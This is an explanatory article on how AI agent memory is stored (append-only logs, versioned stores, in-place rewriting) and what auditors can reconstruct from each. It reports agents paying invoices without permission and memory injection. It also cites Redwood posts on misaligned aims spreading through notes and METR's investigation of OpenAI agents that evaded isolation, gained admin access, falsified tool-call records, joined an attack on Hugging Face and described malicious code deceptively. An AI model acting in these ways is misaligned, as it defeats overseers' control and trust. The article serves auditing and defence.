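# Append-only logs, version control and in-place rewriting of AI agent memory

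## Agent memory and the three ways of changing it

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this software the "harness". It passes inputs to the model, carries out the tool calls the model requests (such as reading a file, sending an email or making a payment) and returns the results. Researchers took a while to agree on this basic definition. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) reports that in 2023 and 2024 some researchers called a system an agent if a prompt got a model to call a calculator, while others required planning, tool use and memory.

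A deployed model's weights, the numbers that training produced, normally stay the same between sessions. Any other information the model uses must be in its context, the text that the harness sends it at each call, including instructions, the conversation so far and tool results. The context is limited in size and does not last. On Anthropic's platform for hosted agents, each session starts with a fresh context by default, and Anthropic's *Using agent memory* warns developers that whatever the agent built up in the previous session is gone.

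Agent memory is text or data that an agent saves in one session and reads in later ones, stored outside the model's weights. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) defines it as the ability to persist, organize and selectively recall information across interactions. In current products it is often a folder of text files. Anthropic's harness shows the agent its memory store as a directory, which the agent reads and edits with the same tools it uses on any other file. *MemFS*, the memory system of the agent company Letta, keeps memories in Markdown files. The harness copies the files in one folder into the prompt on every turn and loads the rest only when they seem relevant. In both systems, a memory can influence the agent only if it gets into the context. The active set is the entries that an agent may retrieve when it acts, as opposed to those the system keeps only as history.

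A transcript, unlike memory, is the full record of one session, including its messages, tool calls and tool results. The UK government's AI Security Institute generates thousands of transcripts when it tests agents, and each one in its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* is the equivalent of dozens of pages. The harness can write a transcript automatically, whereas a model usually decides what goes into memory, and later sessions may get only one line from forty pages of conversation.

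In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting state, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) model a memory record as a value plus seven other fields. They find that most memory systems represent only the value explicitly. Two of the missing fields, provenance and authority, matter most for an audit. Provenance records a memory's source, author and time, and the entries it was derived from. An authority label marks what a memory may justify, given who stated it, so that a user's instruction can authorize a payment but a stranger's email cannot. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that if a system stores a memory without such metadata, a later check can inspect the wording but not the evidence behind it.

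### The same update in three designs

Suppose a coding agent's memory contains the line "Always use tabs, not spaces", and the user then asks for two-space indentation. (Anthropic's documentation uses this correction as its example.) There are three ways to store the change.

An append-only log is a record in which a program can add entries but cannot change or remove existing ones. *PROJECTMEM* (2026) describes such a log for coding agents, in which a new decision can include a field identifying the decision it replaces. The old decision then becomes a superseded entry, which stays in the log unchanged, but the software leaves it out of the summary that the agent reads. If whoever records the new decision forgets to fill in that field, the software treats both decisions as current.

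A versioned store lets the agent edit the text directly and saves every earlier version. In Anthropic's memory stores, each change creates a version that nobody can edit afterwards, and an ordinary read returns the latest one. Letta gets the same effect by committing every memory edit to a repository in git, the version-control system programmers use for source code. A snapshot is a saved copy of the whole memory at one moment.

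In-place rewriting replaces the text and keeps nothing of the old.

| Design | What the agent reads next time | What the storage contains |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only log | Use two-space indentation | Entry 1: tabs. Entry 2: two spaces, supersedes entry 1 |
| Versioned store | Use two-space indentation | Version 1: tabs. Version 2 (current): two spaces |
| In-place rewriting | Use two-space indentation | Two spaces |

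The middle column is the same in every row. The agent will indent identically on the next task under all three designs, which differ only when somebody examines the memory's history. A developer who judges a memory system by how well the agent performs therefore has no reason to prefer one of them.

Real systems do not always fit neatly into one of the three categories. *MoM* (2026) proposes a store with one current value for each item and a graph of the values it replaced, so that the agent can read something as short as a rewritten file and still retrieve older values. In *From Lossy to Verified* (2026), a model overwrites an existing entry with merged text, but the new entry keeps the old one's pointers to its sources. Version histories can also be incomplete because of retention limits. Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days, and the most recent ones for longer, so a memory that changes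 often can lose its early history unless somebody exports it. "Append-only" is a rule that the software follows, and a person with access to the disk may still be able to alter the log. A record built so that later changes can be detected is called tamper-evident, which is a separate property from being append-only.

### Consolidation, reflection and compaction

Users correct some memories directly, as in the tabs example. A language model writes many of the others by reworking existing text.

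In consolidation, a model merges or rewrites several memories into fewer, more general ones. The term comes from the psychology of human memory, where it means stabilizing individual experiences and integrating them into long-term memory (*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, 2026). A system may also store a derivation link, which is a pointer from a consolidated memory back to the entries behind it.

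Reflection is a step in which the agent draws new conclusions from its past experience and stores them as memories. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) traces the pattern to Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation whose characters kept a timestamped stream of observations and periodically turned the salient ones into higher-level reflections. Those reflections went into the same memory as the observations, so the characters could later retrieve both.

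Compaction happens inside a single session. When the context gets too long, a model replaces the older parts with a summary, as Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes for its own service. OpenAI returns an encrypted item that carries the session's state forward and, according to its documentation, is not meant for human interpretation.

Each of these steps can work with more than one storage design. Anthropic's *Dreams* documents a feature that combines consolidation and reflection. A dream is a background job that takes a memory store and up to 100 past transcripts, merges duplicates, replaces contradicted entries with the latest value and adds new insights. It writes the result to a new store and leaves the input store unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one. *When Agents Need to Consolidate Memories* (2026) describes a log-based system that records accepted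 consolidations and rollbacks as new events in the history. An agent can also consolidate its only notes file by rewriting it in place, which leaves no record of what changed.

### Memory as a function of past events

Number the events in an agent's life e₁, e₂ and so on: a user's message, an incoming email, a tool result, a consolidation. Let Sₜ be the memory after event t. Then

Sₜ = f(e₁, ..., eₜ)

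where f stands for all the rules by which the system turns events into memory. Usually the system applies f one step at a time. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, write the step as Sₜ₊₁ = Φ(Sₜ, oₜ, aₜ): the new state depends on the old state, on what the agent observed and on what it did. Taking each observation and action together as one event and applying Φ over and over from the starting memory gives f. Programmers call this a fold, and some systems are built around it. In *L3M* (2026), whose agents keep an append-only log as their only memory of their sessions, everything the model sees is a pure function of the log, meaning that the same log always yields the same text.

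When a language model does part of the work, f may not strictly be a function of the notes, because the model may produce two different texts if asked twice to merge the same ten notes. The usual solution is to record the model's output as a separate event. Replay then copies the recorded text instead of asking the model again.

Anyone with the log and the rules can compute the state, but the log can't be recovered from the state because many different logs lead to the same one. Mathematically, f is many-to-one and has no inverse. A memory that reads "Use two-space indentation" could come from a user who asked for it on the first day or from one who wanted tabs for a year and then changed her mind. Limited storage would eventually guarantee such overlap, since Anthropic caps a store at 2,000 memories of 100 kilobytes each, about 200 megabytes in all, while an agent's history can grow without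 limit. In practice the overlap starts much earlier, because summaries leave out details, and logs that differ only in those details can produce the same summary.

In this notation, the log keeps e₁, ..., eₜ, the versioned store keeps S₀, S₁, ..., Sₜ, and in-place rewriting keeps only Sₜ. The versioned store is therefore similar to in-place rewriting in that it keeps states rather than events. It shows how the text changed between Tuesday and Wednesday, but not which event caused the change, unless the version points to that event. Anthropic's versions include such a pointer for an agent's edits, because the platform attributes each of those edits to a session.

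### The invoice example

An agent handles a small company's bills. It can read the company's email and make payments, and it keeps a memory between sessions. The table gives two versions of one week that differ only in one remark by the user.

| Day | First history | Rival history |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The user tells the agent: "Ask me before paying any invoice." | The same |
| Tuesday | A supplier's email says that invoices under $5,000 are usually paid without approval. The agent notes this, with the email as its source | The same |
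| Wednesday | The agent asks about a $1,200 invoice, and the user approves the payment | The same |
| Thursday | The agent asks about a $3,400 invoice, and the user approves the payment | The user approves the $3,400 payment and adds that the agent may pay invoices under $5,000 without asking |
| Thursday night | Consolidation leaves one line: "Invoices under $5,000 may be paid without asking" | Consolidation leaves the same line |
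| Friday | The agent pays an invoice for $4,800 without asking | The agent does the same |

In the first history, Friday's payment breaks an instruction that the user never withdrew. She approved two particular payments because the agent asked, as she had told it to do on Monday. The $5,000 figure comes from a supplier, who wants to be paid quickly and has no say over how the company approves its bills. In the other history, the same payment is legitimate. The line in memory and the agent's conduct on Friday are identical in both, so an auditor who has only the line cannot tell which history happened.

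This example involves no attack, and the supplier's email could be sincere. A model that reads a remark about usual practice next to two approvals has some grounds for seeing a pattern, but it still had no permission.

### Why this bears on alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what the people responsible for it intend. Developers work on it mostly through training, and they test the trained model before release. But an agent's behavior also depends on its memory. Xu and colleagues write that the agent draws its action aₜ from a distribution π(· | oₜ, Sₜ), which depends on the current observation and the stored state, with the model held fixed. If Sₜ changes, the agent may start to pursue something else, even though the model's weights are unchanged and it would still pass its old tests. Ding and colleagues observe that agents that forget everything between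 tasks have an easier safety argument, which is that the agent behaves well if the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorized. That argument fails for an agent with lasting memory, because the cause of its bad behavior may be a session that ended months ago.

Some experimental evidence suggests that ordinary use is enough to cause this. Xu and colleagues ran simulated 24-turn conversations through OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent that keeps its long-term state in files such as MEMORY.md, using four different models. They then scored the changes to those files for weaker confirmation rules, wider use of tools and looser limits on acting alone. Routine conversations, with no attacker, averaged between 3.90 and 6.66 on this scale, depending on the model. Adding one malicious message to the same conversations gave a similar range of averages, 3.66 to 7.06, which suggests that the routine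 messages caused most of the harm. Xu and colleagues describe the same mechanism as in the invoice example, where the agent turns a local preference or a passing request into a permanent default.

The score rates only what the files contain, though, not any harmful actions that followed. A model wrote the test conversations, but the team reports that runs seeded with real user interactions also showed the effect.

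*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "goal drift" for behaviour that moves away from the original instructions because of biases accumulated in memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes such drift as unfolding over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with no detectable anomaly at any single step. It cites simulations in which behaviour had diverged markedly after about 1,000 interactions, but cautions that this figure is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate, because real inputs may vary much more or much less than simulated ones.

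Freezing the memory would stop the drift, but it would also defeat the memory's purpose, because a user who really does give permission on Thursday expects the agent to act on it on Friday. The builder has to allow that change and still be able to show later that it came from the user. Researchers have studied this problem comparatively little. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded for their survey, 269 deal with retrieving stored state, 88 with auditing it and 27 with rolling it back, though they offer these counts as a rough guide to the field and not a complete tally.

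## What an auditor needs to find out, and what the latest memory alone can show

Suppose the owner of the company in the invoice example notices Friday's $4,800 payment and asks an auditor why the agent made it. The auditor opens the memory, finds the line "Invoices under $5,000 may be paid without asking", and has to establish:

- who stated it
- when it entered the memory
- what it replaced
- which step wrote it (a direct instruction, the agent's own note, a consolidation)
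- who approved the change, if anyone did
- which actions relied on it
- whether the memory reached this wording suddenly or gradually

Whether the agent had permission to pay depends on the source. The owner needs the date and the list of actions to know how many other payments to check. If the change was sudden, the auditor can look for one event, such as an email. A gradual change suggests a fault in how the agent maintains its memory, which has probably affected other lines too. Ding and colleagues would also ask which users, tasks and periods a memory applies to, and whether anyone can undo both the memory and the decisions that followed from it.

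The three storage designs differ in how many of the seven questions they let an auditor answer. In-place rewriting keeps only the latest text.

| Question | Latest text only | Versioned store | Append-only log of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stated it? | No. The text may name a source, but the auditor cannot check it | Only if the version points to a session whose transcript survives | Yes, if each entry names its source |
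| When did it enter? | At most, the date of the file's last change | Yes, from the first version that contains it | Yes, if entries carry times |
| What did it replace? | No | Yes, by comparing versions | Yes, because the earlier entries are still there |
| Which step wrote it? | No | Only if versions name the writer | Yes, if each entry names the step |
| Who approved it? | No | Only with a separate record of approvals | Only if the log includes approvals |
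| Which actions relied on it? | No | Only with a separate record of what the agent read and did | Only if the log includes reads and actions |
| Sudden or gradual? | No | Yes, while the old versions last | Yes |

An auditor can't answer the questions about approval and reliance from any of the designs alone. A log of changes to memory has no entry for Friday's payment, because the payment didn't change it. The builder has to record separately which memories were in the agent's context when it acted. Even that record shows only that the line was in the agent's context. To find out whether the line caused the payment, the auditor would have to rerun Friday's session without it, which requires a snapshot of everything else the agent had at the time.

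Existing logs often lack these fields. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an experiment in which other researchers replayed old agent records through a program that checks for rule violations. The records rarely included approvals and never included times, so the program could do little more than flag every risky type of action, and it flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs. The experiment also gives a reason to distrust a source that appears only in the text, since a single planted line fooled a simple source check on most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by tying each tool result to the call that produced it and ignoring any claims about sources inside the result.

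### What a test of the text can establish

Both histories in the invoice example end with the same line in memory, so a test that uses only that line cannot distinguish them. This is true whether the auditor rereads the line, asks a language model how suspicious it sounds, or loads it into a copy of the agent and tries a thousand simulated invoices. The copy's answers may vary between runs, but any given answer is as likely under one history as under the other.

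Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what this means for the auditor. Suppose that 80% of lines worded like this one come from a user who really gave the permission. Let U mean that she gave it, N that she did not, and r the result of some test of the line. Then

P(U | r) = P(r | U) × 0.8 / [P(r | U) × 0.8 + P(r | N) × 0.2]

The text is the same under U and N, so P(r | U) equals P(r | N) and the two cancel, leaving 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. The auditor's probability stays at its initial 80% however many tests he runs.

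A surviving transcript can change this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if the user did give the permission, a search of the week's transcripts finds her remark 95% of the time, and that if she didn't, the search finds nothing. The auditor searches and finds nothing. The probability that she gave permission is now

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.24 ≈ 17%

If the search had found the remark, that would have settled the matter, as long as the transcript was genuine.

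This argument applies only to histories that end in exactly the same text. If the summarizing model usually adds "as the user asked" when the user did ask, a line without those words is more suspicious, and the auditor should start from a figure below 80%. To get the 80% figure, somebody must have traced a sample of such lines to their sources, which is possible only where the history survived.

The auditor can also ask the owner. In a small company that would probably settle the question quickly, but it works less well when the permission is a year old or when six people give the agent instructions.

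The auditor can still use the latest text to predict what the agent will do next week and to check whether the line contradicts company policy, and the owner can delete the line without knowing where it came from. But suppose there are 100 such lines, and about 20 of them lack a user's permission, but nobody can tell which. Deleting all 100 to get rid of those 20 would also remove about 80 genuine permissions.

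### Three explanations for a line that shifts the agent's aims

The stakes are higher when the auditor suspects scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Suppose the invoice agent's memory contains the line "Keep payment runs moving and don't bother the owner with small discrepancies." An agent that follows this line gives less weight to catching errors and more to finishing. The line could have got there in at least three ways.

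An outsider may have planted the sentence. A supplier who overcharges could put it in an email, and the agent could save it as a rule. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which a web agent read one manipulated product page and saved the page's hidden instructions to its memory. It later recalled those instructions on other websites, where they got the agent past permission checks.

Careless summarizing could also produce it. The owner may have written "don't bother me with small discrepancies today", and a later consolidation may have dropped "today".

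Or the agent may have written the line to serve its own ends, for instance because fewer questions to the owner mean less supervision.

With a full history, an auditor can often tell these explanations apart. If a derivation link leads from the line to the supplier's email and the wording matches, the auditor has good evidence of planting. If the link leads to the owner's message, and "today" is in the message but not in the memory, careless summarizing is the obvious explanation. If the system saved the inputs, the auditor can test this by rerunning the consolidation on them, say twenty times. A summarizer that drops "today" in most runs has a general fault, and the auditor doesn't need a hidden motive to explain the line.

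The self-serving explanation is harder to confirm. It becomes more plausible if the line matches nothing the agent had read, if the agent wrote it during an ordinary session, and if the agent wrote it again after the owner deleted it. An honest mistake could leave a similar record, since models sometimes write down things that nobody told them. The explanations can also overlap. An agent that wanted less supervision could read a hundred emails and save only the sentence from the supplier that served that aim, and the derivation link would correctly lead to the supplier.

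None of these records contains the agent's intent. Some systems save the agent's reasoning or ask the agent for a reason for each change, but the agent writes those words too, and they may be false. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write every audit record because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The AI Security Institute (AISI) calls some of the behavior it observes in tests "cheating", but says the label does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive.

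### Whether misaligned aims can spread through memory

An auditor should judge the self-serving explanation partly by how likely it was before he looked. Much of the published argument about that likelihood comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Its *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* starts from an agent that takes on an unwanted aim only rarely, in some unusual context. If the aim is long-term, the agent has a reason to leave notes that will lead later sessions to share it, which it would not have if the aim ended with the current task. Over many sessions, notes promoting long-term aims would therefore build up in the memory.

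The post's example is an AI that dislikes how its developer treats AI systems and occasionally writes a prominent note about it for future sessions. This dislike might spread gradually or all at once, and might eventually grow strong enough to motivate the AI to take power over the developer. Tests before release could miss it because it was rare or absent at the time, and because testers can't practically simulate the long chain of sessions that led to it. The post calls the whole risk speculative and says that no clear concrete example had appeared.

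A later post from the same organization, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, describes spread during deployment as the most plausible near-term route to an AI that consistently works against its developers, though "still quite unlikely right now". The channels it lists include shared code and the internet as well as memory. Of the developers' risk reports it discusses, only Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos dealt with such spread. Anthropic's main reassurance was that the model was too poor at stealthy long-term planning to avoid notice. The post largely agrees, but predicts that this reassurance will soon stop holding as models improve. It also questions whether a clean record from earlier deployments would be strong evidence about a more capable model.

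The most detailed objection comes from a commenter on *The case for countermeasures*, who argued that competition among notes exerts much weaker selection pressure than reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for results. If training did not produce a power-seeking model, competition among notes probably won't either. Notes that help quickly should also crowd out notes whose benefits come later, since a process that judges notes by what happens six months later gets through very few rounds. The commenter expected sloppy work and cheating to spread in the near term, but doubted that even a deliberate search could find a text that would turn a current model into a schemer while its weights stayed fixed.

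The post's author replied that an agent has little reason in training to care what its later sessions will do, but that it has one after deployment because its work persists. The commenter agreed that long-term thinking is more natural in deployment but did not accept that scheming would follow. The commenter also conceded that memories stored in some form other than text might be worse.

The evidence so far fits the commenter's view better. Xu and colleagues measured a loosening of the agent's rules after routine conversations, which can be explained without a plan. AISI reports that none of the models it tested sabotaged safety research unprompted. In other tests, it gave the model earlier reasoning and actions that had already begun a sabotage attempt, and it says those results "warrant close attention". An agent that reads a bad memory is in a somewhat similar position, although a note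 influences it much less than a half-finished plan does.

*Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals*, a post by a fellow working with AISI staff, lists memory files and compaction summaries among the possible carriers of misalignment. It cites a cyber test in which, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. One agent's misaligned goals lasted through several compactions, and the post suggests that the summaries may have passed wrong assumptions to the next context. Careless summarizing could cause this even if the agent didn't mean to influence its successors.

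The post also sees reason for optimism, because misalignment can spread only through channels that people could in principle watch. It adds that nobody watches all of them, because of cost, privacy and security. It also warns that one misaligned run does not show where the misalignment began.

A history of the memory would help with that last problem. If the system logs reads, the auditor can list the sessions that had the suspect line in context and check whether the agent's behavior changed before or after the first of them. Redwood Research suggests watching how often agents refer to each memory, which requires the same log. It also notes that developers can nearly always reset the AI to its initial state. If they have a snapshot from before the line appeared, they can restore that instead and keep the earlier memories.

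### How much the missing fields matter

Shah and Kathrotia tested how well a program could find the step where a run went wrong from records of varying completeness. They wrote software that makes a record each time the harness moves information, for example when it compacts the context, writes to memory, consolidates memories or carries out an action. Each record gives the time, who acted and under which approval. It also identifies the input and output text, labels how far to trust the source, and lists any user constraints that a rewrite kept or dropped.

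They ran this on 240 multi-step runs. Half were harmless and included approved risky actions, so that a program that raised the alarm at every such action would do badly. In the other 120 they injected faults of six kinds, 20 runs each:

- instructions hidden in something the agent read, with a fake source
- a user's constraint lost in compaction
- a consolidation that gave a claim more authority than its source had
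- an old approval used again after a rollback
- a rollback that left discarded material active on the model's server
- a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions or mishandled untrusted data

For each faulty run, the program traced the records back to the step that caused the failure. The run counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Records available | Faulty step found | Runs out of 120 |
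|---|---|---|
| Full records | 98.3% | 118 |
| Only the checks that need no language model | 91.7% | 110 |
| Full records without the comparison of text before and after a rewrite | 83.3% | 100 |
| Full records without approvals and server state | 65.0% | 78 |
| Full records without lineage | 48.3% | 58 |
| Log of tool calls only | 16.7% | 20 |
| Standard traces | 10.8% | 13 |

Lineage here means the fields that identify which text each piece came from, including derivation links. Removing these fields did more damage than removing any other group. The standard traces, in a widely used format called OpenTelemetry, also produced false alarms on 35% of the harmless runs, while the full records produced none. Recording took little time or storage. The median time was 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight kinds of record and 81.6 microseconds for the eighth, compaction, and the average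 record was 524 bytes. These times exclude the checks that call a language model, which are much slower.

The order of the results is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults, wrote the software and designed the record format, so the format has a place for whatever those faults disturb. Removing lineage reduced the number of traceable runs by 60, and removing approvals and server state reduced it by 40. Those are the sizes of three and two fault groups, so whole kinds of fault seem to have become untraceable when their field was removed. If so, a different mix of faults would have given different percentages.

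Shah and Kathrotia say that tests on live agents still need to be done. Older results on logs from actual multi-agent failures are far lower than theirs. On Who&When, a 2025 benchmark they cite, the best of three initial methods found the responsible step in 14.2% of cases. Later methods have improved on that, but the Who&When logs also lack most of the fields that made the difference in Shah and Kathrotia's tests.

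### An investigation from surviving records

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done and why.

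METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied on surviving records: a copy of the agents' main message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. A message board is not one agent's memory, but the investigators, like an auditor of memory, needed to find out who wrote a text, who read it and what they did next. They did this by tracing messages to the agents that had written and read them, which would have been impossible with the board alone.

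The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the team reconstructed those and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. To estimate how complete the records were, it picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

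The team also revised its report significantly as OpenAI added to the initial set of about 285 transcripts. At first it thought one recurring label referred to a project phase, and it learned only on its third visit that the label was an agent's name.

In about 7% of the transcripts, METR found that agents had falsified the command or result shown for some tool calls. All the changes it found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. METR thought agents were unlikely to have edited the message board in any important way, but could not rule that out because agents had obtained administrator access before OpenAI made the copy.

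The case also bears on the argument about spread, because text from other agents was evidently enough to redirect most of those on the board. Of the 533 agents already active there, over 90% quickly joined the attack, although they recognized that it was outside their task. But most of what the agents shared was ways to cheat the test, much as the commenter on Redwood's post had predicted, and METR does not describe any long-term plan for power.

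METR had more evidence about motive than most auditors will, because it could read the agents' reasoning. It still wrote only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how the test was scored. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious code change with an inaccurate, harmless-sounding description. METR was using other AI agents to review the transcripts, and the one that summarized this episode did not make clear that the first agent had been deceptive.

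## Recording every change in an append-only log

METR's investigators had to reconstruct the times of individual actions from other evidence. A builder can spare auditors that work by having the system log each change to memory as it happens.

Business software has done this for decades. *Event Sourcing* (Fowler, 2005), a guide for software designers, describes programs that may change their data only by processing a stored event. In its ship-tracking example, an ordinary program stores each ship's current port. The event-sourced program also stores the departure from San Francisco and the arrival in Hong Kong, and it can change a ship's location only by processing such events. If other code could change the location without an event, the log would no longer show how the data reached its current state. An agent's memory needs the same restriction. The agent asks the harness for a change,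 and the harness appends an event before it updates the memory.

Databases follow a similar order so that they can recover from crashes. PostgreSQL's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)* defines write-ahead logging as saving a log record of a change before changing the data files. *ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) introduced a recovery method that first repeats the logged history to redo missing updates, then rolls back the transactions that never finished. If an agent's harness crashes after logging a change but before updating the memory, replaying the log restores the missing update. If the harness updated the memory first, a crash could leave a line in memory with no log entry.

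### What counts as an event

An event is anything that changes the memory or that a later change draws on. For the invoice agent, that includes the owner's instructions, incoming emails, tool results, approvals, the agent's own notes, consolidations, corrections and rollbacks. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes a toolkit for building coding agents that also treats compaction as an event. The toolkit adds an entry with the compressed result and a list of the events the model will no longer see. It also marks some events as internal, so the log can contain far more than the model reads.

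The fields should answer the auditor's questions from the previous section. Here is a possible entry for Thursday night's consolidation in the first history of the invoice example, where the owner never gave permission:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Number | 57 |
| Recorded at | Thursday, 23:10:04.512 |
| Held from | Unknown |
| Kind of event | Consolidation |
| Written by | Nightly consolidation job |
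| Derived from | 31 (the owner's instruction), 41 (the supplier's email), 46 and 52 (two approved payments) |
| Replaces | 31: "Ask me before paying any invoice" |
| Approved by | Nobody |
| Authority | None for making payments |
| Text | "Invoices under $5,000 may be paid without asking" |
| Model call | Model version, settings and prompt |

With this entry, the auditor can find the fault in a few minutes. The harness could even have blocked the payment by checking the authority field first.

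The number matters because two events can have the same time. In *L3M*, only one process may append to the log. Every other part of the program puts its signals in a queue, and that process takes them out and numbers the resulting records. Two tools that finish at the same moment therefore can't both write entry 58.

Fowler points out that a program can reverse "add $10 to the account" by subtracting $10, but it can reverse "set the account to $110" only if the event also stores the old balance. Most edits to an agent's memory are like the second example, so the event needs the old text or a pointer to it.

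### Rebuilding the memory by replay

To rebuild the memory, a program starts with an empty one and goes through the events in order. It adds text to the active set when an event adds a memory, swaps the old text for the new when an event replaces one, and removes text when an event deletes one. Events such as an incoming email change nothing until a later event uses them. If the program stops just before Friday's payment, the result is the memory the agent had when it paid. *L3M* uses this procedure to resume a session, to rewind it and to start a second branch from an earlier point, changing only which events it goes through.

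The builder should check regularly that replay works. One way is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, for the rebuilt memory and compare it with the hash of the live memory. *ESAA* (2026) reports that replay with hash checks reproduced the state of two software projects, one with 49 events and the other with 86 from four agents working at the same time. Those logs are much shorter than the log a personal assistant would write in a year, so they show that the procedure works but not how reliable it stays over time.

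Replay also depends on the rules that turn events into memory, and developers change those rules. If a bug left superseded entries in the active set, Fowler's approach would be to fix the code and reprocess the old events, which produces the memory the agent should have had. An auditor who wants the memory the agent actually had on Friday needs Friday's code, including the bug. Fowler suggests, with some hesitation, recording changes to the processing rules as events. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) applies that idea to agents by putting the rules, and every change to them, in the same log as the agent's content.

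### Snapshots and the cost of storage

Replay takes longer as the log grows, so programs usually save a snapshot of the state now and then. To recover the state at a given moment, the program loads the latest snapshot before that moment and replays only the events between the two. If a snapshot is lost, the program can recompute it from the log.

Snapshots use much more storage than events. Take an agent that writes to its memory 10,000 times, with 500 bytes for each event (Shah and Kathrotia's audit records averaged 524) and a total memory of 200 kilobytes:

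| What the system saves | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | 10,000 × 500 bytes | 5 MB |
| Log and a snapshot every 100 writes | 5 MB + 100 × 200 KB | 25 MB |
| Log and a snapshot at every write | 5 MB + 10,000 × 200 KB | About 2 GB |

With a snapshot every 100 writes, the program never has to replay more than 99 events to reach any past state. Two gigabytes is cheap for a single agent, but a company that keeps a separate memory for each of 100,000 customers would need 200 terabytes, against 2.5 terabytes for the middle option. (Git avoids most of this duplication by storing unchanged files only once.)

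The 500-byte figure holds only if events point to long texts instead of copying them. If 1,000 of the writes were consolidations and each event included a 50-kilobyte prompt, the prompts would add 50 MB, ten times the size of the rest of the log. Saving each transcript and prompt template once and referring to it by an identifier avoids this. Time is less of a concern. In *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK*, saving an event took under a millisecond and recovering from a crash took under 20 milliseconds, which is negligible next to a model call.

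### Replaying text that a language model wrote

If a language model wrote part of the memory, replay has to copy the recorded text rather than call the model again. A new call could produce different wording, and the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model since.

If a replay called the model again for Thursday night's consolidation, the model might write "The owner approved two payments under $5,000 this week", which is true and harmless. The auditor would then have rebuilt a memory that the agent never had, and would wrongly conclude that the agent's memory could not explain Friday's payment.

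Fowler met the same problem with exchange rates. If a program looks up a rate on December 5 and replays the event on December 20, it needs the December 5 rate. His solution is to store the reply to every outside query and reuse it during replay. *The Log is the Agent* does the same with replies from models and tools, so a replay makes no new model calls.

An auditor can rebuild the memory from the stored output alone, but needs the inputs, the prompt and the model version to judge it. If a condition such as "today" is missing, the prompt may show that the developer caused the omission, for example by asking for one line per topic. If one version of the model often drops conditions, the auditor can use the version field to find every other memory that version wrote.

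When the auditor reruns a consolidation, he can also leave out one input, such as the supplier's email, to see how often the $5,000 rule still appears. He should save the results in a separate copy, not in the log, because they show only what the model tends to write.

### When a fact held and when the system recorded it

An entry needs two times, because a fact can become true before the agent hears about it. Each event in Fowler's sample code stores when something occurred and when the program recorded it. Zep is a memory system built on a graph of facts, and its open-source engine is Graphiti. Zep also tracks both times, according to *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026).

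Say that on March 1 the owner of the company really did allow payments under $5,000. She lowers the limit to $2,000 from June 1 but doesn't tell the agent until June 4. On June 3, the agent pays a $3,100 invoice without asking.

| Entry | Limit for paying without asking | Held from | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | March 1 | March 1 |
| 2 | $2,000 | June 1 | June 4 |

The payment was over the company's limit because entry 2 applied on June 3. But the log contained only entry 1 at that point, so the agent was following its latest instruction. The payment would look proper if the log had only the "recorded" column, and the agent would seem to have ignored its owner if the log had only the "held from" column.

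To find what the memory at time A implied about time B, a program ignores entries that were recorded after A or took effect after B. It then uses the remaining entry that took effect last. If two took effect on the same day, it uses the one recorded later.

The harness can read the recording time from a clock. A model usually has to infer when the fact became true from remarks such as "since Monday", and it can get this wrong. The log should therefore treat that time as a claim and name its source too.

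### ChronoMem and undoing changes in plain language

ChronoMem combines a log with snapshots and lets the user undo changes by describing them. It runs on Google's Agent Development Kit, an open-source framework, and stores its data in an SQLite database. When the user says "I moved to NYC", ChronoMem performs these steps as a single transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do:

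1. It appends an event with the next number and the current time.
2. It creates a new version, with a snapshot of the whole memory and a short description of the change.
3. It moves a pointer, HEAD, to the new version.

The agent reads only the version that HEAD points to. ChronoMem uses the most storage of the options in the storage table, but it can restore any version without replaying the log.

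A user can ask for a rollback by version number or in words, such as "undo the update about small invoices". For a request in words, ChronoMem searches the descriptions of past changes twice, once for matching words and once for similar meaning. It then gives each version v a combined score:

score(v) = 1 / (60 + rank by words) + 1 / (60 + rank by meaning)

A version ranked fifth by both searches scores 2/65, or about 0.031. A version ranked first by one and twentieth by the other scores 1/61 + 1/80, or about 0.029, so the formula favours versions on which the searches agree. A separate ranking model reorders the best candidates, and ChronoMem restores the top one by loading its snapshot and moving HEAD back.

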